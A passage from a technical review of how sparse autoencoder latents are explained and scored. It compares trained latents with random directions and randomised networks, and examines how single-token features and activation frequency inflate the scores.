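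Korznikov and colleagues have independent reasons to doubt that autoencoders find the network's real features. They built artificial activation vectors from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. A BatchTopK autoencoder reconstructed 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent. A plain TopK autoencoder recovered far more, and it recovered nearly all of them in a simpler test where every feature was equally frequent. These experiments show that good reconstruction is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features, but they did not involve explanations.

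The frozen encoder is the version closest to a random-direction baseline, because it is the only one that keeps the directions that activate the latents random. About 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, so its mean score could be at most about 0.79, if all of those had scored 1 and the rest 0.7. The trained autoencoder's mean was about 0.11 higher than that maximum, and the actual gap is almost certainly larger.

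The 30% still needs explaining, because three quarters of the latents in Paulo and colleagues' random autoencoder scored 0.59 or less in detection. The procedure probably accounts for part of the difference, since it also gave trained latents higher scores (a mean of 0.90, compared with a median of 0.74). The frozen encoder also had learned thresholds and about three times as many active latents per token.

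Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. This could explain good results in sparse probing, where researchers search the whole autoencoder for the best latent for each concept. It is less convincing for explanation scores, because the 200 latents were sampled at random, and a randomly chosen latent is no more likely to match a concept in a larger autoencoder. The scores more likely arise because many random directions, given a high enough threshold, are active mainly on one cluster of similar text that a short phrase can describe.

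The revised version of the paper recommends training all three baselines alongside any new autoencoder and comparing the results separately on each measure, not as a single pass-or-fail test. For explanation scores, this means giving the most weight to the frozen encoder's result. A new autoencoder could barely beat a frozen decoder and still have found activation patterns that are much easier to explain than random ones.

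## Do single-token features raise scores?

A unit that activates on only one token is among the easiest to describe, and it can score almost perfectly even if the network has learned nothing. Autoencoders often produce such latents, including when the network under study has random weights. A random direction can also resemble a single-token unit, especially in early layers and in tests that rely on the strongest activations.

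### Why one token is easy to explain

Suppose a latent is active only on the token "papers". The explainer can easily find this rule because "papers" is the only active token in every passage it receives. The scorer can also apply the rule easily. In detection it can search each passage for the word, in fuzzing it can check whether the highlighted token is "papers", and in simulation it can predict a high activation at "papers" and 0 everywhere else.

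The score suffers little even if the latent's activation varies from one occurrence to the next. If the activation at "papers" has mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, and the word is rare in the test passages, the simulation score is approximately

$$r \approx \frac{m}{\sqrt{m^2 + s^2}}$$

If *s* is half of *m*, the score is 0.89, although the explanation leaves out whatever causes the variation.

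A unit that depends on context is harder to explain and score. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The explainer has to find that condition, and the scorer has to apply it.

Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on a one-layer transformer and found many single-token latents in those with few latents. This surprised them, because a network can predict what follows a given token from simple statistics about pairs of tokens, without using its MLP layer. In larger autoencoders, one latent for "P" at the start of a word split into many latents for "P" in different contexts, and one autoencoder had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to "the" in different contexts. A single-token latent may therefore be a coarse summary of several context-dependent features, and it could easily score higher than the more precise latents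 that replace it in a larger autoencoder.

### A random direction near the input

The residual stream starts out as the embedding of the current token, a vector that the network stores for each token in its vocabulary. The layers then add information, much of it from earlier in the text. If **e**ₜ is the embedding of token *t* and **c** is everything the layers have added so far, the activation of a random direction **r** is

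$$\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{e}_t + \mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{c}$$

In early layers, the second term may be small compared with the first. If so, the direction has nearly the same activation at every occurrence of a token, so it in effect ranks the whole vocabulary by activation.

As an illustration with invented numbers, take a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a random direction whose activation depends only on the current token. Suppose its activations follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, for common and rare tokens alike:

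| Activation | Number of tokens in the vocabulary |
|---|---|
| Above 0 | 25,000 |
| Above 1 | 7,900 |
| Above 2 | 1,100 |
| Above 3 | 68 |
| Above 4 | 2 |

The top two tokens are "harbour", with activation 4.2, and "invoice", with 4.1. In a collection of 50,000 fragments of 64 tokens, "harbour" appears in 12 and "invoice" in 15, so the top 20 fragments are the 12 with "harbour" and 8 of those with "invoice". An explainer given five of these 20 will receive both words about 95% of the time, and may write "the words 'harbour' and 'invoice'". The five top passages for scoring come from the same 20 fragments, so each contains one of the two words.

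The explanation leaves out the other 24,998 tokens on which the direction is active after rectification. How much this costs depends on the test:

| Test of the explanation | Score |
|---|---|
| Top-and-random simulation, direction rectified at 0 | 0.49 |
| Top-and-random simulation, threshold at 3 | 0.99 |
| Random-only simulation | About 0 |
| Balanced detection across the activation range, threshold at 3 | 0.55 |

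In the first test, the scorer finds the highest activation in each top passage but misses all the weaker ones. A threshold of 3 removes nearly all the weaker ones, so the score becomes almost perfect. Ten random passages will almost never contain either word, so the scorer has nothing to predict. In the detection test, active passages come equally from each tenth of the range between 3 and 4.2. Only the top tenth contains the two words, so the scorer finds 10% of the active passages and correctly rejects all the inactive ones. The resulting score is close to the 0.54 that Paulo and colleagues found for their random autoencoder, though the agreement may be a coincidence.

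Directions in real models are probably messier than the one in this example. A threshold doubles the example's top-and-random score, but it made no noticeable difference to random directions in Pythia-70M. Context probably matters more in practice, and the top passages may contain many different tokens. However, tokens with similar meanings tend to have similar trained embeddings, so a direction's top tokens might be "harbour", "port" and "dock", and the explainer would describe what looks like a concept.

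### How well a lookup table predicts activations

Bills and colleagues tested how much of a neuron's behaviour depends on the current token alone. Their baseline was a lookup table of the neuron's average activation for each token, which they used to predict activations on new passages without considering context. Atkinson and Feucht report that Bills and colleagues compared this table with GPT-4's ordinary explanations and with explanations GPT-4 wrote after seeing only the table's top entries.

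A table of averages is useful as a baseline because no other prediction from the current token alone can have a higher correlation with the activations, at least on the text used to build the table. Its correlation is

$$r_{\text{table}} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[a \mid t]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(a)}}$$

where 𝔼[*a* | *t*] is the unit's average activation at token *t*. The fraction is the share of the variance that comes from differences between tokens. If that share is one half, the table scores 0.71, and an explanation has to score higher to show that it captures something about context. On new text the table will do somewhat worse, because its averages for rare tokens rest on only a few occurrences.

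The table holds tens of thousands of numbers, but a short explanation can name only a few tokens. Scoring GPT-4's explanations of the top entries tests how much of the table a sentence can capture. For the invented direction above, the table would predict every activation perfectly, while the explanation based on the top two tokens scored 0.49 after rectification. So a high table score shows that a unit depends on the current token, but the unit could still be an arbitrary direction that responds to half the vocabulary.

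Bills and colleagues also tried a baseline computed from the network's weights. The project's documentation, copied on Ecosyste.ms, defines the input weight between a token and a neuron as the dot product of the token's embedding with the neuron's incoming weights, after rescaling each coordinate by a learned factor. This requires no text, but it ignores everything earlier layers add to the embedding.

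The researchers looked for neurons that these token baselines predicted poorly and found many non-trivial ones that depend on context, including neurons that respond to similes. They also published a list of neurons that GPT-4's ordinary explanations described well but token lists did not. Bills and colleagues called most of their highest-scoring neurons uninteresting, which would make sense if many of those neurons respond to single tokens, but their announcement doesn't give a reason.

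*Neuron to Graph* (2023), which represents a neuron's behaviour as a graph of tokens and their contexts, uses a different table. For each token, it stores the highest activation seen in ten passages. It predicts 0 for tokens that did not appear in those passages and applies a threshold to predict whether the neuron fires. This favours recall, since one strong activation on "stop" is enough to predict firing at every later "stop". A second table favours precision by also requiring the five preceding tokens to match. Researchers could apply both tables to latents and random directions. If the first table predicts a unit well on new text, context probably matters little for that unit.

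### Autoencoders trained on untrained networks

Heap and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that token identity can produce high scores without learned computation. They trained autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, using five versions of each model:

| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
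| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Learned | Random |
| Re-randomised throughout | Random | Random |
| Step-0 | Random, from before training | Random, from before training |
| Control | A new random vector at every occurrence | Learned |

In the re-randomised versions, each weight matrix is drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix. Step-0 uses Pythia's published initial weights, which can be much larger or smaller overall than the trained ones. In every version except the control, all occurrences of a token enter the network as the same vector, even if that vector is random.

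The main autoencoders used the TopK rule with 32 active latents per token, had 64 times as many latents as input dimensions, and were trained on 100 million tokens of web text. Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder. They used a compressed version of Llama 3.1 70B to explain the latents and then to score the explanations by fuzzing, with AUROC as the measure.

For Pythia-6.9B, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped across layers, while the control was near chance. The pattern was similar in many other settings and under detection scoring. The study (ICLR 2026) gives these scores only in charts, so readers can't calculate an exact margin. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score does not guarantee that an autoencoder has recovered features the network learned and uses.

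The result was similar for Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M with ten times as much training data, and for Pythia-160M with between 16 and 128 times as many latents as dimensions. In a check on Pythia-1B, autoencoders with only twice as many latents as dimensions and four latents active at once reconstructed the activations much less accurately than the main autoencoders, but their explanation scores were similar. When an autoencoder was trained on just 1 million tokens, however, its scores fell sharply in later layers.

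The control shows that the scores depend on consistent token embeddings. But it also removes all other information about the text, because the trained layers receive noise and can't detect a topic or a phrase. The control's low score therefore doesn't prove that the randomised versions score highly because of single-token features rather than other patterns in the text.

### Why an untrained network keeps the tokens apart

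A random network can preserve much of the structure in its input. Suppose an input vector is **x** = D**z**, where **z** lists the strengths of a few active features and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\mathbf{z}$$

The same features are active with the same strengths, but they now lie along the columns of WD. An autoencoder can still find them if those columns remain distinct enough. If each token has its own embedding, some of the features it finds may each represent a single token.

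A transformer also contains nonlinear functions, so Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random MLP and trained autoencoders on the input and output. The data had 512 sparse features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at once. At the input, the data was much easier to reconstruct sparsely than normally distributed noise, as expected. At the output, the difference was much smaller because the MLP had made the noise easier to reconstruct sparsely. A random network may therefore preserve sparse structure, create it, or do both. Heap and colleagues leave open which matters more in transformers.

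In earlier work on chess, autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. Language may be different because a rare word such as "serendipitous" is already close to a concept, while a chess concept such as a knight fork doesn't correspond to a single rare input. If this explanation is right, the high scores for random networks depend partly on language and might not appear with other kinds of data.

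### Measuring how many tokens a latent responds to

To find out whether the latents were equally complex, Heap and colleagues measured the entropy of each latent's activations over tokens. They took the passages that had been shown to the explainer, added up the latent's activation on each vocabulary token *v*, and divided by the total to get a share *p*ᵥ. The entropy is

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

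With base-2 logarithms, a latent that is active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its activation equally among eight tokens has an entropy of 3. The tokens' positions and surrounding context do not affect the entropy.

In the trained models, entropy rose with depth, so latents in later layers were less specific to single tokens. In the randomised models, entropy was generally lower and did not rise in this way. The control had high entropy in every layer because its latents did not respond consistently to any token. Trained and randomised models could therefore have similar average scores even though their latents responded to different kinds of patterns.

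Single latents from Pythia-6.9B show the same distinction. In the randomised versions, latents with lower entropy tended to have higher scores, as expected if single-token features raise scores. The relationship was weaker in the trained model because some latents had both high entropy and high scores. These latents are active on many different tokens that still fit the explanation. In the control, entropy was high, scores were low, and the two were unrelated.

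The control shows that high entropy alone is not a sign of an abstract feature. A unit with low entropy may also respond to more than one or two tokens, because the measure uses only the passages with the highest activations. With a threshold of 3, the invented "harbour" and "invoice" direction would have an entropy of about 1 over its top 20 passages, yet it would be active on 68 tokens. Measuring entropy over passages from the whole activation range would distinguish this direction from a unit that responds to only two tokens.

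A random sample of latents in the appendix also shows that explanations don't always identify a shared token. Each of the six sampled latents from the step-0 model and the re-randomised model with trained embeddings has one token that appears in all three of its top passages: "trainers", "papers", "Fest", "lat", "small" or "tasks". The explanation for "papers" includes the word. The explanation for "lat" refers to common nouns, proper nouns or adjectives in various contexts, but doesn't mention the fragment shared by "latimes", "Dovlatov" and "superlativeness". A better explainer might therefore raise the scores of randomised models even further.

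### Smaller models and the one-layer comparison

Heap and colleagues report that randomised versions of smaller models such as Pythia-70M scored relatively low, and the gap between trained and randomised models narrowed as models got larger. They suggest that scores rise with model size because the autoencoders also get larger, which makes each latent more specific.

The autoencoder sizes make this plausible. With 64 times as many latents as dimensions, the autoencoder for Pythia-70M has 32,768 latents, fewer than the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The one for Pythia-6.9B has 262,144, or about five for every token. But in the check on Pythia-160M, scores stayed fairly stable across autoencoders with about 12,000 to 98,000 latents. The small autoencoder on Pythia-1B, with about 4,000 latents, also scored similarly to the larger ones. Autoencoder size is therefore unlikely to explain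 the whole gap, and some property of larger networks may also contribute.

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues made a similar comparison between a one-layer transformer and a copy in which they shuffled the entries of every weight matrix. Heap and colleagues say this work showed that explanation scores separated the trained network from the shuffled one. The evidence in the 2023 paper's appendix is less clear-cut, because latents from the shuffled network had a higher median score than those from the trained one when Claude predicted activations from explanations.

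The scores from the shuffled network formed two groups. The first group, single-token latents, scored very highly. Bricken and colleagues defined these as latents whose most active token was the same in all 20 passages from the top activation interval. The shuffled network had more of them than the trained network, and they were more consistent because they were active on the same token even at low activations. The remaining latents scored about as well as polysemantic neurons and worse than the comparable latents from the trained network.

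The choice of test passages probably helped the single-token latents. Of the 60 short passages in the test, 20 contained the latent's most activating tokens in other contexts. A latent that responds to every "span" will be active in these passages too, so an explanation that only names the word predicts this correctly. But a latent that responds to "the" only in mathematical writing may be inactive in them, and its explanation has to describe that context well enough for the scorer to predict this.

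The trained network did score higher on other measures. A human rater gave its latents higher scores on a rubric that also covered their effects on the output. In another test, Claude used each explanation to judge which next tokens the latent would promote, and chance accuracy was 0.5. The median accuracy was 0.74 for latents from the trained network, 0.53 for neurons and 0.50 for latents from the shuffled network. The single-token latents from the shuffled network were easy to recognise in text but had no meaningful effect on the network's predictions.

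Both studies found that latents from a random network can match or beat the average activation-based score of those from a trained network. Bricken and colleagues' results also show that separating out the single-token latents can reveal an advantage for the trained network that doesn't show in the average.

### What this means for random directions

Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on untrained networks, so the latents could learn to isolate individual tokens. Their results therefore do not show that random directions are easy to explain. A random direction overlaps only slightly with any one token's direction, so it rarely responds cleanly to a single token.

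Single-token features may increase the margin over random directions as well as the latents' own scores, because an autoencoder can find the direction and threshold that separate "papers" from the rest of the vocabulary, while a random direction rarely separates it. A large margin would then show that the autoencoder has found a distinct pattern, but the pattern could come from the vocabulary and not from anything the network learned.

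This may partly explain why Cunningham and colleagues found the largest margins in the early layers of Pythia-70M. Heap and colleagues' entropy results show that latents in trained models become less specific to single tokens with depth, and those margins also shrank with depth. But the two studies used different autoencoders and scoring methods, and neither calculated the margin without single-token latents.

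Researchers could test whether single-token features raise scores by calculating the margin separately for single-token latents and all others, and by reporting how well a lookup table predicts each unit. If the margin disappears without the single-token latents, the average provides little information about more complex features. Excluding these latents from the main score would go too far, because a language model has to represent the current token somehow, and a latent that does so cleanly is a correct finding, even if it is uninteresting.

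## Do frequently active features score higher?

The answer depends on the scoring rule. Detection scores can rise or fall with activation frequency, depending on how researchers label the passages they draw at random. Simulation scoring on random passages favours frequent units, because rare ones hardly activate in the sample. In trained autoencoders, the most frequently active latents generally seem harder to explain than the rest. A rectified random direction is active more often than almost any latent, so all of these effects influence comparisons between random directions and latents.

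### How often a random passage contains an activation

Take a window of 21 tokens, one token with ten on either side, and a unit with activation frequency *p*. If the tokens are independent, the chance that the unit is inactive on all of them is (1 − *p*)²¹, so

$$P(\text{at least one activation}) = 1 - (1-p)^{21}$$

The chance rises quickly with frequency and passage length. Paulo and colleagues used 32-token passages, and *SAEBench* uses 128-token passages.

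| Activation frequency | 21 tokens | 32 tokens | 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| 1% | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 5% | 0.66 | 0.81 | above 0.99 |
| 50% (rectified random direction) | practically 1 | practically 1 | practically 1 |

A direction that is active on half of all tokens would miss a 21-token window about once in two million draws.

Real activations often come in runs, which lowers these figures. Suppose a latent is active on 5% of tokens, always in runs of 50. A random 21-token window then has about a 7% chance of containing an active token, compared with 66% if the activations were scattered at random. Two units with the same activation frequency can therefore be active in very different numbers of passages.

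### Detection when the random passages are active

In *SAEBench*, ten of the 14 test passages are random. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the benchmark to 90 autoencoders and defines the correct answer for each passage by whether the latent activates in it. The more often a latent activates, the more of the ten random passages count as active. The table gives the average accuracy of three fixed ways of answering, assuming 128-token passages with independent tokens.

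| Activation frequency | "None" every time | "All" every time | Only the four chosen passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.99 |
| 0.1% | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.91 |
| 1% | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| 5% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 |

At 5%, the explanation "most text" is correct for nearly every passage. A narrow explanation that fits the four chosen passages is wrong about the other ten, even if it accurately describes the latent's strongest activations. A rectified random direction could therefore score 1.00 or 0.29, depending on whether the explanation is based on half the tokens being highlighted or on a theme in the top passages. Balanced accuracy wouldn't resolve this, because it is undefined when there are no inactive passages.

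The same effect complicates comparisons between autoencoders. *SAEBench* found that explanation scores often improve when fewer latents are active at each token, and that they generally rise with the number of latents. Both changes lower the average activation frequency, which is the number of active latents per token divided by the total number. With 65,536 latents, it is about 0.03% if 20 are active per token and 1.5% if 1,000 are. A latent with that frequency would be active, on average, in 0.4 of the ten random passages in the first case and 8.6 in the second. Some of the improvement may therefore come from latents being active in fewer of the random passages, and not from clearer latents. Frequencies vary so much within an autoencoder, however, that the average is only a rough guide.

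Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the explanation score becomes less informative when latents are active more often. They compared each autoencoder's explanation score with its steering score, which measures how well researchers can change a model's output by adding latent directions to its activations. Among autoencoders with about 50 active latents per token, the two scores ranked the autoencoders moderately similarly (a Kendall rank correlation of 0.54). With about 520 and 820 active latents, the correlations were −0.22 and −0.05, neither clearly different from zero. These autoencoders have about 16,000 latents, so the average activation frequency rises from 0.3% at 50 active latents to 5% at 820. Each correlation is based on only 15 autoencoders, and steering may itself work differently when many latents are active.

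Researchers could instead treat every random passage as inactive without checking. A correct explanation then loses points whenever a random passage activates the unit. In a test with equal numbers of active and random 21-token passages, a perfect explanation of a unit active on 5% of tokens would score 0.67. An explanation that covered just the strongest tenth of the activations could score 0.95, provided that all the active passages came from that tenth.

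*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), which follows the *SAEBench* protocol, describes the random passages as non-activating. That description would be accurate if each passage were checked and the active ones discarded. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) also tested each explanation on 100 active and 100 non-active passages, and the average score was 0.72. An explanation that just said "most text" would score 0.50 on such a test.

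Filtering is easy for rare units but impractical for frequent ones. Finding 100 inactive passages of 32 tokens would take about 140 draws for a unit active on 1% of tokens, 2,900 at 10%, and more than 400 billion at 50%. Clustering would shorten the search, but the inactive passages might be odd text, such as tables or runs of punctuation. An explanation could then score well by describing something common in ordinary prose but missing from those passages. Some filters also remove rare units. *Beyond a Bag of Features* drops latents that have no activation above one millionth outside their top positions, because they have no weaker activations to test.

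Fuzzing penalises frequent units in a different way, because they have more highlighted tokens and each one has to fit the explanation. Suppose an explanation covers 90% of a unit's active tokens. With one token highlighted, a strict scorer accepts 90% of the correctly highlighted passages. With 16 highlighted, as for a random direction in a 32-token passage, it accepts 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%. The explanation "most text" doesn't help here either, because it fits the wrong highlights as well as the right ones.

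### The threshold for "active"

All of these frequencies depend on how large an activation has to be before it counts. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, studied Boltz-1, an open model that predicts protein structure from a chain of amino acids, called residues, which serve as its tokens. The paper counts a latent as firing only when its activation reaches 60% of that latent's maximum.

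Such a rule would make a random direction fire much less often. If its activations are normally distributed around zero and the highest in a large sample is five standard deviations above zero, the threshold is three standard deviations. The direction then fires on 0.13% of tokens instead of 50%, and the chance that it fires in a 21-token window drops from nearly 1 to 0.03, so random passages can be used as negatives again.

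The threshold also affects whether an explanation is correct. One latent in the Boltz-1 study responds most strongly to glutamine. With the threshold at 60% of the latent's maximum, 65% of the residues on which it fires are glutamine, but at 15% only 8% are. For a latent that responds to leucine, the share falls only from 100% to 67%. Both would look like fairly clean detectors of one amino acid at the high threshold, but the explanation "glutamine" would be mostly wrong at the low one.

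*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) measured how accurate explanations of language model latents were at different activation levels. Transcoders are similar to sparse autoencoders, but they learn to predict an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single activation vector. On passages that activated the latents only weakly, explanations of transcoder latents were still more accurate than explanations of autoencoder latents. A threshold that excluded weak activations would hide some of this difference.

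### Simulation and the size of the sample

Simulation scoring doesn't use labels that could be wrong, but scoring only on random text understates the scores of rarely active units, as Cunningham and colleagues warned. The gap can be large. Suppose two latents activate at 10 on the words named in their explanations and show only weak noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, everywhere else. One activates strongly on 1% of tokens and the other on 0.1%. Over a large body of text, their explanations would score 0.99 and 0.95. But in a sample of 640 random tokens, the rarer latent has a 53% chance of never activating strongly, which makes its score zero or undefined. If those samples count as zero, its average score would be about 0.46, while the more common latent's would stay at about 0.99. A rectified random direction would be active on about 320 of the 640 tokens, so a small sample is enough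 to measure its score fairly well.

A low random-only score isn't always an underestimate. For each of 17 latents, Jedryszek and Crook calculated the score of a perfect scorer that predicts 1 at every occurrence of the amino acid the latent responds to most and 0 elsewhere. Ten of the latents respond to that amino acid only in particular contexts. For those ten, the median correlation was 0.10 over all the protein data, and the median score was 0.08 on random windows and 0.47 with top-and-random scoring. The other seven also respond weakly to the same amino acid in many other contexts, and their medians were 0.69 over all the data and 0.68 on random windows.

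Scoring on random windows was therefore accurate for these latents, while top-and-random scoring rated an overly broad explanation of the restricted ones far too highly. Random sampling probably works better here than it does for text. There are only 20 standard amino acids, so a 64-residue window usually contains the one named in the explanation, including occurrences where the latent does not activate. For a language model, a random sample of text may not contain the relevant word at all.

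Rarely active features can also be less consistent. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 to measure how often a feature that is active on a text stays active on a paraphrase of it. Features active at least half the time stayed active in 95.6% to 99.8% of cases, compared with 58.5% to 65.0% for those active 0.5% to 5% of the time.

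Frequency alone explains part of this gap, since a feature that is active half the time would still be active on an unrelated text half the time. But rare features also tended to be close to the cutoff between selected and rejected latents, where a small change in wording can make them inactive. An explanation based on meaning would then predict an activation that doesn't occur. This study measured persistence, not explanation scores, so it shows only one way rarity could lower those scores.

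### Dense latents in language models

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), Sun, Stolfo and colleagues define dense latents as those active on more than 10% of tokens. They describe these latents as difficult to interpret from their activation patterns alone.

Dense latents could be a by-product of training, in which case low scores for them would not matter. To test this, Sun and colleagues removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the layer 25 activations of Gemma-2-2B and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. The new autoencoder learned far fewer dense latents than the original. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of other latents did not have this effect, and longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents. Dense latents therefore seem to reflect something in the network's activations.

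Many dense latents also come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions, so that the two latents cover the two halves of one line. Sun and colleagues measured this by multiplying the cosine similarity of two latents' encoder directions by that of their decoder directions, and taking each latent's highest product with any other latent. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. A rectified random direction and its opposite also cover the two halves of a line. A dense latent is a much closer learned counterpart to a rectified random direction than a sparse latent is.

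Several types of dense latent have a clear role that ordinary explanation scoring would probably miss:

- **Position latents** track the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. A short excerpt may not show where the paragraph began.
- **Alphabet latents** promote or suppress next tokens that start with a certain letter. One is active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R. The text that activates it need not contain that letter.
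- **Context-binding latents** follow different topics in different texts. One pair seemed to separate casino facts from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

Sun and colleagues steered the model towards one of a pair of context-binding latents and had a language model judge which latent's examples the new text resembled. For the 11 pairs on which steering worked best, the judge rated 2% to 5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, and 53% to 80% unclear when they came from other texts. No single short description of the topic would fit such a latent, although its direction has a predictable effect within a text.

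An average over latents can hide dense ones almost completely. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that the usual average over uniformly sampled latents fails to penalise an autoencoder for having frequent latents that are hard to interpret. They tried weighting each latent's score *S*ᵢ by its activation frequency *p*ᵢ:

$$\bar S_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{\sum_i p_i S_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

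Suppose an autoencoder has 100 dense latents, each active on 20% of tokens and scoring 0.55, and 15,900 others, each active on 0.2% of tokens and scoring 0.80. The ordinary average is 0.80, because fewer than 1% of the latents are dense. But the dense latents account for 39% of the activations at a typical token, so the average weighted by frequency is 0.70. The weighted average describes more accurately what a person would find if they looked at all the latents active on a given sentence. But frequencies change with the text, and Smith and colleagues found their weighted results hard to interpret because they depended so heavily on the dataset.

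Training an autoencoder to avoid frequent latents would raise its average score but might not improve the autoencoder. *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, a forum post, describes a penalty for this purpose. A commenter objected that frequent latents could be the axes of a space the network uses all the time. If so, splitting them into rarer latents could improve the scores while moving the autoencoder further from the network's own features.

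### The Boltz-1 result

The most direct comparison by firing frequency comes from the protein model. Jedryszek and Crook used intruder detection, which doesn't require an explanation of the latent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 receives four windows in which a latent fires and one from elsewhere, and has to pick the odd one out. They counted a latent as interpretable if Claude was right at least half the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

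They first compared latents that reappear when the autoencoder is retrained against those that don't, matching the two groups on activation frequency. They found no difference, and they say this is because the matching had placed both groups in a high-frequency band where almost no latent was clearly interpretable. They then sampled latents between the 20th and 60th percentiles of frequency, and 17 of the 141 they tested passed.

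This supports the view that very frequent latents are harder to interpret, but Jedryszek and Crook give no pass rate for the high-frequency band, so the size of the difference is unknown. Even in the lower band, only 12% passed. The autoencoder keeps 256 of its 2,048 latents at each residue, so the average latent is active on up to 12.5% of residues, and the upper band probably consists of latents that are dense by any standard.

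The judge may also be partly responsible. A simple rule based only on which amino acids were highlighted picked the intruder 36% of the time, slightly more often than the judge did (34%). A frequent latent that tracked some structural property shared by many amino acids would probably fail this test.

Active negatives were not a serious problem in the lower band. The latent under test fired somewhere in the intruder window in 5.8% of trials, mostly for the densest latents. Excluding those trials changed overall accuracy only from 0.343 to 0.340. The 60% threshold for firing probably helped, because latents reach it much less often than they have any positive activation.

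### The case for matching frequency

Scoring random directions whose thresholds match the latents' activation frequencies would split the margin into two parts:

$$\text{margin} = \underbrace{(\bar S_{\text{latents}} - \bar S_{\text{matched}})}_{\text{direction}} + \underbrace{(\bar S_{\text{matched}} - \bar S_{\text{rectified}})}_{\text{frequency}}$$

Without the matched directions, only the total margin between a latent and a random direction is known, not how much of it comes from frequency. In the 14-passage test with labels based on actual activations, a scorer that always answers "none" gets 0.71 for a latent active on one token in 10,000 and 0 for a rectified random direction. This margin of 0.71 comes entirely from frequency, since the scorer ignores both explanations. If the scorer always answers "all" instead, the margin is −0.71.

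The second term may be small under other rules. The 2023 forum study's test of offsets on random directions suggests this for top-and-random simulation, but the test covered one small model. Its result also can't be carried over to detection, where frequency determines which passages count as active.

Raising an arbitrary direction's threshold makes it active less often. If that alone improves its score, the improvement is not evidence that training found a meaningful direction. This is a reason to match on activation frequency, even though matching gives the autoencoder no credit for learning to find rarely active units.

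For detection, researchers should match latents and random directions on the share of passages in which they are active, as well as the share of tokens. Otherwise, latents that activate in runs will have different negatives from their random counterparts. Researchers should also match across the whole range of frequencies and report the margin for each band. The first Boltz-1 comparison matched on frequency but found nothing, because it covered only a band in which almost every latent failed.

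## How large are the reported margins over random directions, and how far can they be trusted?

The reported margins range from 0.02 to 0.24, but only some of them are measured against random directions. Each margin in the table is the difference between the two reported scores, and a dash marks a missing figure.

| Study and units | Model | Scoring rule | What was random | Random score | Unit score | Margin | Units per set |
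|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* (2023), latents | Pythia-70M | Simulation | Directions | chart only | chart only | chart only | 40–150 |
| Cunningham and colleagues (2023), latents | Pythia-70M | Simulation | Directions | chart only | chart only | chart only | 150 per layer |
| Paulo and colleagues (2025), latents | Gemma 2 9B | Fuzzing | Directions, with TopK | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.21 | – |
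| Same, latents | Gemma 2 9B | Detection | Directions, with TopK | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.20 | – |
| Same, top 32 neurons | Gemma 2 9B | Fuzzing | Directions, with TopK | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.07 | – |
| Same, top 32 neurons | Gemma 2 9B | Detection | Directions, with TopK | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.05 | – |
| Korznikov and colleagues (2026), latents | Gemma-2-2B | Detection | Autoencoder part: frozen encoder | chart only | 0.90 | chart only | 200 |
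| Same, latents | Gemma-2-2B | Detection | Autoencoder part: frozen decoder | chart only | 0.90 | chart only | 200 |
| Same, latents | Gemma-2-2B | Detection | Autoencoder part: soft-frozen decoder | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 200 |
| Same, figures from the abstract | Gemma-2-2B | Detection | Autoencoder part: not specified | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 200 |
| Bricken and colleagues (2023), latents | One-layer transformer | Predicting promoted tokens | Network: shuffled weights | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.24 | – |
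| Heap and colleagues (2025), latents | Pythia-6.9B | Fuzzing (AUROC) | Network: random weights | chart only | chart only | chart only | 100 |

Only the first six rows test random directions. All four printed margins over random directions come from Paulo and colleagues, who made the directions sparse with the TopK rule. The two projects that scored plain random directions show their averages in charts rather than printed numbers. The only other printed figures for random directions are the human annotators' results for BERT.

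Korznikov and colleagues also compared trained and randomly initialised autoencoders on CLIP, a vision model, but they judged the results by eye, using images from four points in each latent's activation range. Some trained latents in two of the layers showed clearer concepts than random ones, but many in the other two layers were ambiguous.

### Putting the margins on one scale

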